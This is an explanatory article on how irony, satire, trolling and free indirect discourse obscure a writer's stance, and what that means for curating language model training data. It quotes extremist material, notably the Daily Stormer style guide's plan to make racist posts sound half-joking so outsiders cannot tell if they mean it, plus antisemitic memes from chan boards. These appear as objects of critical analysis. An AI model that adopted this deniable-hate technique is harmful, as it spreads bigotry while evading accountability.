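# Irony, satire, trolling and free indirect discourse in language model training data

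## What it means for a text to endorse harm, and when that is hard to tell

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people wrote, much of it on the web. Some of this text repeats harmful views. Often the writer clearly holds these views or clearly rejects them, as a historian does when quoting a propaganda leaflet. In other cases the writer's attitude is hard to tell. Satirists write in the voice of people they despise, forum users post bigotry as a running gag, and novelists slip into the thoughts of characters they may or may not admire. Developers who select and clean training data must decide how to handle such text, usually with little to go on except the words.

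### Stance, endorsement, use and mention

Linguists use the term "stance" for the attitude a writer expresses in a text. Biber and Finegan defined it in 1988 as the "overt expression" of an author's or speaker's attitudes, judgments or commitment concerning a message, and *Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (2023) still starts from their wording. An author can take an endorsing, condemning or reporting stance toward a harmful view, or no stance at all. An author endorses a view by putting it forward as their own.

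Emotional tone is an unreliable sign of stance. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but hostile to Trump. The guide defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and people can answer without showing any feeling.

Whether a text endorses harm is a separate question from what its writer privately believes. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, found 28 distinct usages of "stance" in 19 studies. They distinguished a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude in the psychologist's sense, which is a private evaluation, and they expect the two to be imperfectly related. In trolling, which means posting to provoke a reaction whether or not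 the poster believes what is posted, the stance can have no relation to the attitude.

A harmful sentence can also appear in a text that argues against it. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "bananas have a peel", from mentioning it, as in "'bananas' has seven letters". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to counterspeech, the replies people write to rebut hate speech or misinformation. For example, one poster calls the mRNA vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and another replies that the claim that it is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of words shared by claim and rebuttal averaged 3.44 words. People writing informally also tend to leave out quotation marks around the words they repeat.

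GPT-4, the best performer of the models in that experiment, mistook 20% of the hate-speech rebuttals and 23% of the misinformation rebuttals for uses of the harmful claim. It also made more moderation errors on the rebuttals it had misread, labeling 15.8% of them as hateful or false, against 4.5% of those it had read correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but rebuttals still overlap in wording with the claims they rebut.

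Someone can also use a sentence without asserting it, even with no quotation marks or attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion credits the logician Gottlob Frege with separating the content of an utterance from its force, which is roughly what the speaker does with that content. Someone who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella salesmen in the street uses the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. An older version of the entry adds that one can recite "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" merely because it sounds beautiful. In the umbrella example, the word "if" shows that the speaker isn't claiming that it is raining, but satirists, trolls and novelists often give no such signal.

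### Three specimens

A work of fiction has an author, who wrote the text; a narrator, the voice that tells it; and characters, the people in the story. Any of them can hold views that the others reject. In an ordinary newspaper column, the author is also the narrator, so readers are right to attribute its opinions to the columnist. But they carry this habit over to texts where the narrator's views are not the author's.

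Jonathan Swift, an Anglo-Irish clergyman, published *A Modest Proposal* anonymously in Dublin in 1729. Its narrator is good with figures and wants to relieve Irish poverty by selling poor families' infants as meat. He says an American acquaintance in London told him that a healthy, well-nursed child of one year is "a most delicious, nourishing, and wholesome food, whether stewed, roasted, baked, or boiled". Taken literally, this is a claim about food that supports a plan to eat children. The essay is satire, a work that imitates or exaggerates a view or a person in order to criticise it. Swift was attacking those who let the Irish poor starve and those who counted them like livestock. But the narrator stays in character throughout, so readers have to infer what Swift thought, and a reader who sees only the line about stewing and roasting has very little evidence of it.

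The next example is an invented forum post: "Day 212 of asking the council to put every left-hander on a bus out of town. You have all seen what they do to scissors." Regulars on the forum post some version of this every day, and others answer with laughing faces. Taken literally, the post demands that a town expel some of its residents and makes an accusation to justify it. The example uses left-handers because few readers have strong feelings about them, but moderators are familiar with posts like this about persecuted minorities. At least three different people could have written exactly these words: one who finds the idea of hating left-handers absurd and therefore funny, one who does want them gone and has noticed that jokes get past moderators, and one who repeats the gag because everyone on the forum does.

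Gustave Flaubert's novel *Madame Bovary* came out in a Paris magazine in 1856. Emma, the wife of a dull country doctor, drifts into two affairs and then poisons herself. After her first adultery she looks in the mirror, delighted, and Flaubert writes, "So at last she was to know those joys of love" (the English is from the trial speeches in Project Gutenberg's *The Public vs. M. Gustave Flaubert*, 2004). This is free indirect discourse, narration that gives a character's thoughts in the narrator's grammar, with no quotation marks and no "she thought". Holm, in *Polyphonie et esthétique de la réception*, recovers the thought by putting the French back into the first person, roughly "at last I am going to possess these pleasures of love". In Flaubert's wording, the sentence could pass for the narrator's own statement that adultery brings joy.

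In January 1857 the prosecutor Ernest Pinard read this passage to a Paris court as evidence of an offence against public morals. The literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss later argued that Pinard had mistaken Emma's thoughts for the narrator's judgment. Holm disagrees, and the speech supports him. Pinard said that *she* glorified adultery and *she* sang its song, so he knew whose thoughts they were. He complained that nobody in the novel condemns her, and he told the court of Flaubert's own conscience, "I know not what the author thinks". Flaubert's lawyer, Sénard, replied that disillusion and remorse follow within a few lines, and that the whole book works toward "the excitation of virtue through the horror of vice". The two lawyers agreed that the joy was Emma's but disagreed about Flaubert's stance, so identifying which character holds a view doesn't settle whether the author endorses it.

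### Hidden, ambiguous or missing

All three specimens put a harmful view in plain words with no disclaimer. They differ in what there is to find behind the words.

In *A Modest Proposal*, Swift had a definite stance and hid it behind a narrator. If two readers disagree about whether he wanted people to eat children, one of them is wrong. His name, his other writings on Ireland and the rest of the essay will show which, though finding out may take work.

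The poster who wants left-handers gone and says so as a joke also has a stance, and he benefits from keeping it unclear. Sympathisers can take the post as a call to action, and if a moderator objects, he can say he was only joking. A 2017 column on Poe's law in LitReactor, a site for writers, quotes the *Wired* journalist Emma Grey Ellis on people who wear "irony as a defense" in this way. Presenting extremist content as a joke, so that its authors can deny meaning it, is called ironic extremism. Reading more of what such a poster says in public may not help, since he writes his public posts so that he can deny meaning them. Something he wrote in private, to people he trusted, would be better evidence.

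Someone who repeats a joke because everyone else does may have no settled stance. Grimmelmann (2018), in *The Platform is the Message*, gives a seemingly harmless example. In 2015 the satirical newspaper *The Onion* ran an opinion piece by an imaginary toddler who was determined to eat a laundry detergent pod. By early 2018 people were filming themselves eating the pods, and Facebook and YouTube had promised to remove the videos. Grimmelmann could not sort the clips into advocacy, parody and commentary. Some people praised the look of the pods and then warned viewers not to eat them, and he could not tell whether they meant the warning or were joining the craze. He borrows the professional wrestling term *kayfabe* for a pretence that performers and audience keep up together, each knowing that the other knows, but some teenagers did not recognise the pretence and ate the pods.

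Grimmelmann also doubts that any meme is ever "entirely sincere or entirely ironic". This is probably too strong, since a committed racist can make a meme and mean all of it. But it fits someone who habitually posts the left-hander gag, for whom "do you endorse this?" may have no true answer before it is asked. In that case, an annotator who must tick either "endorses" or "condemns" will record a stance that does not exist, and better information would not help, whereas it would correct an annotator who misread Swift.

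Flaubert is harder to classify. Sénard would have grouped him with Swift, as an author whose moral purpose a careful reader can find, but Pinard looked for that purpose in the book and could not find it.

### Poe's law

The best-known statement of the difficulty is Poe's law, which began in a debate about creationism on christianforums.com in August 2005. One member told another that it was a good thing he had added a winking face, since people might otherwise think he was serious. Nathan Poe, another member, replied that without a winking face or some equally obvious sign of a joke, any parody of a creationist will fool somebody into thinking it sincere. Others soon extended the law to parodies of extreme views in general, which is how it is usually stated.

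Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, shows that people use "Poe's Law" to mean several different things. The weakest version is that readers will keep confusing parodies of religious extremism with sincere statements, which Aikin regards as little more than a truism about sarcasm, satire and irony. A bolder version is that every parody page has a sincere counterpart at least as extreme. This leads to the version that matters most for sorting text, which is that a parody page with no overt cue cannot be distinguished from a sincere one by its content, because outrageousness is not evidence of a joke when equally outrageous people are known to be sincere.

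Aikin asks what happens to an argument when people believe these versions, without trying to prove any of them. His main example is Landover Baptist, a website that parodies American fundamentalism and publishes letters from readers, most of whom take it at face value. The letters can't show how often readers are fooled because, as Aikin points out, the owners probably print only the ones from people who were. He adds that the joke is not hard to detect, because the site links to a shop that sells atheist T-shirts, though that cue is outside the text of the parody.

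Platforms have tried to deal with the problem by requiring writers to signal their intent. Facebook's rules at the time of Grimmelmann's essay allowed users to share someone else's hate speech to raise awareness of it if they "clearly indicate their purpose". Swift would not have met that requirement, and stating the purpose clearly would make most satire worse.

### How web text becomes training data

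Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes very large copies of the web made this way, and AI developers use them alongside their own. Extraction software then keeps the main text of each page and discards most of the rest, such as menus, images and sidebars. This step can remove cues to an author's stance, such as the link to the T-shirt shop or the laughing faces under the left-hander post.

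Developers next filter out duplicates and spam. Many also use software to score each document for harmful content and drop those above a threshold. What counts as harmful depends on the filter's instructions or training examples. Some developers prefer recontextualization, in which a language model rewrites a harmful document so that it explains the harm instead of voicing it. In annotation, the developer leaves the document unchanged and adds a tag or comment that identifies what is wrong with it.

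What survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position *t* the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token that came next and N is the number of tokens. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what the author wrote. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as helpful answers to questions, and is a large part of what turns a predictor of web pages into an assistant.

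The formula has no term for the author or the author's attitude, so a token from Swift counts as much as one from a cookbook. The attitude can still matter because it affects what comes next. Soon after the line about stewing and roasting, Swift's narrator recommends the new meat to landlords, who "have already devoured most of the parents". A model that treated the essay as sincere advice on food would assign that remark a very low probability, and one that had picked up the satire would assign it a higher one. Under the left-hander post, the next comment might be another joke about scissors or a time and place to meet. To the extent that earlier tokens hold clues to the writer's attitude, a model that uses those clues will predict better, so training pushes models to use them.

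How far such text pushes a model is an open question. A model can also reduce its training loss just by learning that "left-hander" tends to come shortly before "bus out of town", without representing the text as a joke. An early experiment shows how readily a language model imitates voices in its context. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a thread from the far-right forum Iron March, and it continued the thread with convincing replies from several different far-right viewpoints. It had evidently learned how various extremists write. The experiment doesn't show which of those views, if any, the model would express if a user asked for its own.

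Developers and the people who curate their data must therefore decide whether to keep such text, remove it, rewrite it or label it. The choice depends largely on an empirical question, which is whether a model trained on Swift's narrator, the left-hander gag and Emma's rapture learns that people write such things for reasons of their own, or learns to endorse what they wrote.

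## How irony and satire signal a meaning they do not state

Most readers of *A Modest Proposal* understand that Swift did not want anyone to eat babies, although he never says so in the essay. The essay is an example of irony, which means saying something while signalling an attitude toward it that differs from sincere assertion. Irony depends on readers working out what the writer left unstated, and philosophers and linguists disagree about how they do this. The disagreement matters for sorting text because each account implies a different list of things that a reader must know besides the words.

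### Three accounts of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a cooperative activity with rules, which he called maxims. The maxims in *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) include being relevant, avoiding obscurity and not saying what you believe to be false. Someone who breaks a maxim quietly, as a liar does, is liable to mislead. To "flout" a maxim is to break it so blatantly that hearers can't miss it. If they still assume that the speaker is cooperating, they will look for another meaning he is trying to convey, which Grice calls an implicature.

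In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and both A and his audience know it. A says, "X is a fine friend." The audience can see that A doesn't believe this, and that A knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean some related proposition, and Grice takes the most obviously related one to be the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend.

The first half of this reasoning fits Swift well, since he didn't believe that people should eat infants and could expect readers to realise it. The second half doesn't fit, because the contradictory of the narrator's proposal is that people should not eat the children of the poor, and people in Dublin already agreed with that. Reversing the essay sentence by sentence works even worse. When the narrator remarks that the old and sick poor "are every Day dying, and rotting, by cold, and famine, and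 filth", and adds that he is not in the least pain about it, Swift means the description of the poor but not the indifference to them.

Reversing the literal meaning comes closest to working near the end of Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, where the narrator says "let no man talk to me of other expedients", such as taxing absentees, buying Irish goods and teaching landlords some mercy. Jack Lynch's notes to the essay identify these as serious proposals, several of which Swift had argued for elsewhere. A reader therefore has to reverse the narrator's refusal to discuss them but take the proposals themselves literally.

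Everyday irony raises similar problems for Grice's account. *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014) discusses a passenger who asks a driver known for keeping his tank full, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" She is mocking him, but a question has no opposite for her to imply. Grice later noticed another problem. A man points to a car with a shattered window, says that all its windows are intact, and then explains to his baffled companion that he was being ironic. He has said something blatantly false and meant the contradictory, but nobody would call it irony. Grice concluded that the remark lacked a critical judgment or a hostile attitude, an attitude that makes up most of the message in Swift's essay.

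The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson dropped the idea of reversal and argued that an ironist echoes a thought and shows that she dissociates herself from it. They first set out this theory in English in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), which starts from the difference between using words and mentioning them. The echo need not be a quotation. In their *Irony and relevance* (1998), one person promises to be ready at five at the latest, and the other can answer "Sure, you'll be ready at five", which echoes the promise, or "It's a great virtue to be on time!", which echoes a general norm. An ironist can also echo thoughts attributed to imaginary people.

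This makes better sense of Swift. His narrator claims to improve on the schemes of other "projectors", or planners. He calls poor wives "breeders" and calculates like a stock farmer. Of 120,000 poor children born each year, he would keep 20,000 for breeding, only a quarter of them male, and sell the rest at a year old. A carcass fetches ten shillings, nursing costs two, and the mother keeps eight. Swift was echoing a way of reasoning about the poor, not an actual plan to eat children, and carrying it to a conclusion that people who reasoned this way would have rejected. This fits Sperber and Wilson's account, since they think exaggeration makes it more obvious that the echoed thought is out of place.

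They also argue that anyone can echo a general norm at any time, which is why people so often blame by seeming to praise. A speaker can echo a view that goes against such norms only if she and her hearers can attribute it to somebody in particular. When John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, Mary's remark "John was certainly knocked out early" works as irony only if someone had expected or hoped that he would lose. If this is right, readers can recognise ironic bigotry as an echo only if they know that real people hold such views.

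The echo account explains Swift's narrator less well. He has a knowledgeable American friend, and he can't profit from the scheme because his wife is past childbearing and his youngest child is nine. These details build up a character rather than echo anyone's opinion of the poor. Sperber and Wilson accept that irony can combine with pretence and parody, but they treat this as an addition to the echo, whereas Swift's character narrates the whole essay.

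According to *On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984), an ironist pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience, and intends her real addressees to see through the pretence and so discover her attitude. Swift's narrator is injudicious, and he seems to imagine an audience of gentlemen who will consider the price of a carcass without flinching. Swift's actual readers can observe both the narrator and this imagined audience.

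But a reader who sees through the pretence still doesn't know whom Swift was attacking. Popa-Wyatt objects that it makes no sense to mock an invented speaker, so the theory must explain how the mockery reaches a real target. She also points out, about a related version of the theory, that pretending to assert something doesn't show what the speaker believes. An actor playing a murderer also pretends to assert things, without revealing his own beliefs. And Swift doesn't keep up the pretence consistently. His narrator hopes to sell children to landlords, yet remarks that they have already devoured most of the parents, which is an odd thing to say about customers and sounds much more like Swift himself.

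Popa-Wyatt's solution joins the two theories. By pretending to hold one view, the ironist echoes another. The pretended view may be a caricature, but the echoed view is one that somebody holds or might hold. Swift pretends to think that poor children should be raised for food, and he echoes something like the belief that the poor are a cost to manage and a source of rent. This version is probably the most useful for people labelling documents, because they can ask first whether the writer means the words and then, if not, which real view the words stand in for.

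Even the first of these questions may not have a yes-or-no answer. Sperber and Wilson expect borderline cases because attitudes vary by degree. Their example is Mark Antony's funeral speech in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, more ironically each time.

### Satire and its target

A satirist criticises a target outside the text, such as a person, an institution or a way of thinking, and wants readers to think worse of it. An ironist need not criticise anyone, as when someone says "lovely weather" in a downpour. Theorists of irony also speak of a "target", but they mean the thought the ironist dissociates herself from, which can be as vague as a hope that things would go well.

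Irony need not criticise wrongdoing. Sperber and Wilson discuss a woman whose husband has fiddled his travel expenses to buy her a present. "You're so naughty", she tells him, echoing and rejecting the criticism that other people might fairly make. So knowing that a text is ironic isn't enough to determine its stance, because a writer can be ironic about the harm or about the people who object to it.

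A reader of satire therefore has to find the target as well as notice the irony, and can easily do one without the other. Most people shown only Swift's line about stewing and roasting would not take it for sincere advice, but they might think it was a sick joke about babies or Americans.

A satirist means some of what his satire says. Swift's narrator dismisses several serious remedies, including an appeal to the Irish to stop acting like "the Jews, who were Murdering one another" as their city fell. The comparison is almost certainly Swift's own. The narrator also ironically praises "good Protestants" who have left Ireland to avoid paying tithes to the established Church. Lynch explains that they were Dissenters, Protestants outside that Church, and that Swift, who was one of its clergymen, rejected their principles. A reader needs to know something about Swift's life to see that he meant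 the first remark but not the second.

### What a reader has to know

Grice lists what hearers rely on to work out an implicature: what the words mean and refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that speaker and hearer both have all of this and know that they do. A bare copy of a text preserves only the words, so the rest has to come from the reader or from the place where the reader found the text.

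The most useful background knowledge for recognizing satire is about the author and the target. Swift published *A Modest Proposal* anonymously in 1729, so a Dubliner who didn't know he had written it couldn't use his record of defending Irish interests as evidence that it was satire. The venue also matters. Readers today often meet the essay in an anthology or a classroom, where someone has told them that it is satire.

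The text also contains cues, some of which depend on what the reader knows. Swift's narrator cites "a grave Author and eminent French physitian" on birth rates after Lent, and Swift's own note names him as Rabelais, who wrote comic satires. The narrator's friend credits the idea of eating adolescents to a man from Formosa, now Taiwan. This was George Psalmanazar, an impostor who invented an account of the island in which its people sacrificed 18,000 boys a year. A reader who doesn't recognise these men takes them for two properly cited foreign authorities.

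Other cues require less background knowledge. The narrator of Swift's "A Modest Proposal" admits that some scrupulous people might censure the butchering of twelve-year-olds as "a little bordering upon Cruelty", and almost any reader can tell that "a little" is an absurd understatement. Exaggeration requires an intermediate amount of knowledge, because the reader must know roughly how far people who sincerely hold the view are prepared to go.

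### Defoe's *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*

In 1702 Daniel Defoe misjudged how much his readers would recognise. Queen Anne had just come to the throne, and hostility to Dissenters was rising, especially in the High Church wing of the Church of England. Defoe was a Dissenter. According to History Today's *Daniel Defoe Put in the Pillory*, the government paid him to write in its favour. He had also written tracts calling for more toleration.

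Late that year Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet in the voice of a High Church zealot. It opens with a fable about a cock that has to roost on a stable floor among horses. Afraid that they will crush it, the cock gravely proposes that everyone stand still so that nobody treads on another. The fable is aimed at people who ask for peace only once they have lost their advantage. The zealot goes on to compare the Church to Christ crucified between two thieves, the Catholics and the Dissenters, and urges his readers to crucify the thieves. He wants the Dissenters banished and their preachers hanged.

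Defoe drew heavily on real High Church sermons and took their position to extremes to make it look ridiculous. Some readers suspected satire, but others believed the pamphlet. The Dissenters did not find it funny, and several eminent High Churchmen endorsed it, "unwarily or perhaps with a sense of humour", according to History Today.

The authorities soon traced the man who had carried the text to the printer, and identified Defoe through him. They offered a substantial reward, and Defoe went into hiding, where he published an explanation saying that readers had misunderstood him. In February 1703 the House of Commons had the hangman burn the pamphlet, and in May an informer gave Defoe up for the reward. He seems to have planned to defend himself by proving that leading High Churchmen had seriously said the same things he had written in jest, but he pleaded guilty to seditious libel and asked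 for mercy, saying he had not meant to be taken seriously. According to *No Defense* (1988), a study that draws on the court records, his case came before the justices at five sessions of the Old Bailey, not two.

The court sentenced Defoe to stand three times in the pillory, pay a large fine and stay in prison until he could find sureties for seven years of good behaviour. Crowds sometimes killed people in the pillory, but they threw flowers at Defoe while his friends sold copies of the pamphlet. He then went back to Newgate prison, and his brickworks went bankrupt. In November the government paid his fine out of secret service funds and released him, and within a year he was working for it as a newspaper writer and a spy.

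All three accounts of irony help to explain the misreading. Grice's flouting has to be blatant, and Defoe broke the maxim so quietly that he misled people. He echoed the sermons so closely that readers could not detect his attitude to them. In Clark and Gerrig's theory, an ironist normally only imagines the uninitiated audience, but Defoe had a real one, and its members bought the pamphlet. Readers could not tell that he was being ironic because real clergymen had said the same in earnest, which was also Defoe's intended defence.

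### Poe's law in numbers

Poe's law becomes more precise as a calculation about evidence. Suppose that a text is either sincere or a parody. Before reading it, a reader has some expectation about how much of what appears in that venue is sincere. The words then shift this expectation according to how much likelier a sincere writer would be to produce them than a parodist would. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds:

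odds(sincere | words, venue) = odds(sincere | venue) × P(words | sincere) / P(words | parody)

The first term on the right is the prior odds for the venue, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio of the words. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 2% probability is odds of 2 to 98.

The joke post that demands a bus out of town for every left-hander could also be written sincerely. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of such posts are sincere on a forum where people go to laugh at bigots, and 60% are sincere on another forum. If bigots and parodists are equally likely to write these exact words, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the wording gives no evidence of sincerity either way. The probability that the post is sincere therefore stays at 2% on the first forum and 60% on the second.

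A cue that is ten times as likely in a parody as in a sincere post, such as a mock citation of a scissors manufacturer, lowers the likelihood ratio to 0.1. On the first forum, the odds that the post is sincere fall from about 0.02 to 0.002, or a probability of about 0.2%. On the second, they fall from 1.5 to 0.15, or about 13%, which is still high enough to worry a moderator. On the first forum, a cue only about twice as likely in a parody would lower the chance of sincerity to 1%, but on the second it would have to be about 150 times as likely.

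The strong form of Poe's law that Aikin identified implies that, without an overt cue, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a sincere writer and a parodist are about equally likely to produce the text. Defoe's case was roughly like this. He copied the zealots' language, and readers of the anonymous pamphlet had every reason to expect sincere zealotry that year, so the churchmen who believed him were not reasoning badly. Swift's essay was less likely to be misread. Hardly anyone sincerely proposes eating infants, so the words alone put the odds of sincerity close to zero.

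The calculation allows only for sincerity and parody, so it leaves out posters who repeat a gag without any settled stance. It also treats a cue as equally informative everywhere, which is often false. A winking face is good evidence of a joke on a forum where only jokers use it, but poor evidence where sincere bigots have learned to use it too. *Animating Irony*, an essay on irony in political movements, describes online communities that exploit Poe's law to disguise genuine belief.

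The same words are therefore different evidence in different places, and copying a text without its venue loses some of that evidence. If a crawler collects the left-hander post equally often from both forums, 31% of the copies are sincere. If the cleaned dataset keeps only the words, its users can do no better than give every copy a 31% chance of being sincere. That is about fifteen times too high for copies from the first forum and about half what it should be for copies from the second. A curator who recorded each copy's forum could use the correct figures, 2% and 60%.

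## Trolling and extremist humour that is ambiguous on purpose

Swift needed readers to see through his narrator, because an essay that everyone took literally would have attacked nobody. Some people who post extremist jokes online are ambiguous on purpose, unlike Defoe, whose ambiguity was a misjudgment that put him in the pillory. These posters want one group of readers to take a post seriously while everyone else is unable to show that it was serious.

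### One post, two audiences

The man who wants left-handers gone and words his demand as a running gag is writing for two audiences. Forum members who share his view know him or the board well enough to know he means it. Outsiders see a silly post about scissors, and anyone who objects looks humourless once he says he was joking.

Deliberate ambiguity works only if the extremist chooses words that a joker might equally well have written, which keeps the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule close to 1. His allies interpret the post using what they already know, so he doesn't have to put that in the post.

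Stoner (2023), in *Schrödinger's Joke*, compares deliberately ambiguous extremist humour to the physicist's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone opens the box. One of her examples is Richard Spencer, an American white supremacist, who ended a conference in November 2016 by hailing Trump, "our people" and victory. Members of the audience gave Nazi salutes. When asked about this, Spencer said they had saluted "in a spirit of irony and exuberance". The comparison is slightly misleading, because Spencer held his beliefs before anyone asked about the salutes, but it was still undecided whether he would have to answer for sincere salutes or ironic ones.

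Bricker (2025), in *The degenerative aesthetics of the dankest meme lords*, argues that far-right posters often want to provoke earnest condemnation of something they have framed as laughable, because the condemnation amuses their friends and shows who doesn't belong. Critics therefore have to choose between leaving the post unchallenged and giving the posters the reaction they want.

### The Daily Stormer's instructions to its writers

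Posters rarely explain this method in writing, but Andrew Anglin, who runs the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer, did so in a 17-page style guide for its contributors. In 2017 the journalist Ashley Feinberg published the whole guide in HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*, along with chat logs in which the site's administrator used it to recruit writers. He offered them $14.88 per article, a sum that refers to a white supremacist slogan and to "Heil Hitler".

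The guide covers spelling and formatting, but Anglin also gives instructions on tone. He recommends racial slurs but wants them to sound "half-joking", because "genuine raging vitriol" puts most people off. Under the heading "Lulz", a corruption of "LOL" that means laughter at someone's expense, he writes: "The unindoctrinated should not be able to tell if we are joking or not." He wants his writers to sound like racists who mock the stereotype of racists because they don't take themselves too seriously. He calls this "obviously a ploy" and adds that he does want to gas Jews.

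Anglin wrote the guide for people he wanted to work for him, so he had much less reason to pretend in it than in his public posts. The guide shows that at least one publisher planned the ambiguity, and why he did.

Anglin wanted humour to keep outsiders unsure. He also wanted it to make the site enjoyable, so that readers who came for "curiosity or the naughty humor" would meet the same few claims again and again. He compared this to adding cherry flavour to children's medicine. An openly racist joke can entertain those readers without leaving outsiders unsure, so humour alone doesn't show that a writer is hiding his stance. Anglin also told writers to quote mainstream news articles at length, to borrow some of their credibility. A crawler that saves a page from the site will therefore collect paragraphs of ordinary journalism along with the propaganda.

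May and Feldman, in *Understanding the Alt-Right*, describe the "just joking" response as a shield against accusations of racism and their consequences, which in parts of Europe can include prosecution for Holocaust denial. HuffPost went further, telling readers who wonder whether such people mean it that "they always, always do". That is a fair description of Anglin. But the guide covers a single site, with paid writers and a stated aim of spreading "nationalism and anti-Semitism to the masses", so it can't show why an unpaid stranger repeats one of the site's jokes elsewhere.

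### Jokes that look badly made

Many of these jokes are memes, pictures with captions that users copy and alter. Bricker, a literary scholar, argues that their appearance makes it easier to deny that they are serious. He lists shaky drawing, heavy pixelation, clashing fonts, typos and visible cut-and-paste marks, and calls the style "degenerative aesthetics". A meme that seems to have taken thirty seconds to make looks like something nobody should take seriously, however long it really took.

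His main example is a harmless meme from about 2015 that borrows a scene from the film *X-Men: First Class*. In the scene, a man asks a shapeshifter to show him her real self, and she changes form until she reveals it. The meme's maker, who posted as gwlk, pasted a series of crudely cut-out cartoon frogs over her face and wrote, "This took me longer than I care to admit."

Bricker accepts that people of every political persuasion make memes this way, but claims that only the far right uses the look to excuse extreme humour in advance. His evidence for "only" is weak, since the meme he examines most closely isn't political and he deliberately leaves out the most racist ones. The more modest claim, that a careless look helps someone who wants to say he was joking, is convincing. The software that extracts training text from web pages can keep the typos, but it discards the blurred picture and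 garish lettering that led viewers to treat the meme as a throwaway joke.

### Anonymous boards

Much of this humour developed on "chans", message boards where people post images and comments, usually without a username. The best known is 4chan, which reportedly attracts more than 20 million visitors a month. Each site has many boards, including /pol/, for "politically incorrect", and often /k/, for weapons. Keen (2020), in *Online Subcultures and the Challenges of Moderation*, stresses that many users go to the chans just to talk about video games, anime or music, but that anonymity and light moderation encouraged trolling and bigotry on several prominent boards.

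On anonymous sites, readers can't judge a post by what its author has written before, and many of these sites delete old threads as new ones arrive. Regulars can't point to an account to prove they belong, so they prove it by knowing how people there talk. *Extremist Chan Culture* (2024), from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, finds that users of these sites build group identity mainly through in-jokes and slang.

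Slurs work as a sign of membership on a message board because most people won't use them. Someone who posts one casually shows that he accepts the board's rules and doesn't mind what outsiders think, and he gains standing by going further than the last person. The vocabulary also changes. After the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, an unarmed Black man who was out jogging, users of the site 8kun began to write "jogger" in place of a racial slur. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a racist sentence for a complaint about runners.

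In-jokes pick up new meanings as they move between groups. Matt Furie drew Pepe the Frog for a 2005 comic about friends who smoked weed and ate pizza. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Memes & the Extreme Right-Wing* (2023), 4chan users turned Pepe into a meme in 2008, and celebrities such as Katy Perry later shared it. In late 2014 members of the alt-right, a mostly online far-right movement, set out to reclaim the frog from "normies", their word for ordinary people, and pictures of Pepe as a Nazi multiplied. Donald Trump then retweeted a picture of himself as Pepe, and in 2016 Hillary Clinton's campaign called the frog a symbol associated with white supremacy.

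Pepe also kept his older meanings. When the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, listed Pepe as a potential hate symbol that year, it noted that most Pepes online were not bigoted. A mention of Pepe in a post is therefore weak evidence of anything unless the reader knows who posted it, where and roughly when.

### The CREST study

Most writing about the chans relies on a few notorious examples, but Crawford, Keen and Suarez-Tangil (2021), in *Memes, Radicalisation, and the Promotion of Violence on Chan Sites*, counted what users shared. Working for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, they used a crawler to collect about 135,000 images from 17 boards on 10 chan sites between March and June 2020. They chose politics and weapons boards because these had known links with the far right and with attack planning, so their results don't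 describe boards on other subjects, such as anime.

The researchers used software to give each image a perceptual hash, a code that is nearly the same for similar-looking pictures, and to group the near-copies. They then ranked the images by how often they appeared and, separately, by how many sites they reached. They also spent months reading the boards to learn how people used the pictures and, according to CREST's *Memetic Irony and the Promotion of Violence within Chan Cultures*, interviewed 12 experts.

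CREST calls many memes "malleable" because they have no fixed meaning and take on extremist meanings only in an extremist setting. "Comfortable Pepe", for example, shows the frog resting under a blanket, and people often posted it just to say they felt lazy or smug. In May 2020 a 4chan user posted it in a thread about the protests over George Floyd's death, with the comment "Everything is burning! :D".

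The most common image, appearing 743 times, was "Yes Chad", a blond, blue-eyed man with the caption "Yes." One user posted it in reply to a thread with the message that Black lives do not matter. Another posted it when someone asked ironically whether everyone on /pol/ was a fascist. Crawford and colleagues think the meme replaces the irony with a plain affirmation of the racist view in both cases. This seems right for the first reply, but the second is harder to judge because "Yes" is also the obvious deadpan answer to a sarcastic question.

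Other images did have a fixed meaning. The researchers found 21 variants of the "Happy Merchant", a caricature of a Jewish man rubbing his hands, and they consider it antisemitic in any context. Even so, the image alone is not enough to tell whether a particular person who posted it hates Jews or wanted to shock someone.

The difference between the two rankings matters for the mask theory of ironic extremism. The most frequent images mostly looked like ordinary memes, and their antisemitism tended to come as a joke or a visual stereotype. Only five of the 200 most frequent images showed an explicitly violent scene. Of the 20 images that spread most widely between sites, 12 referred to antisemitic conspiracy theories, and many were long passages of text saved as pictures, some with no attempt at humour.

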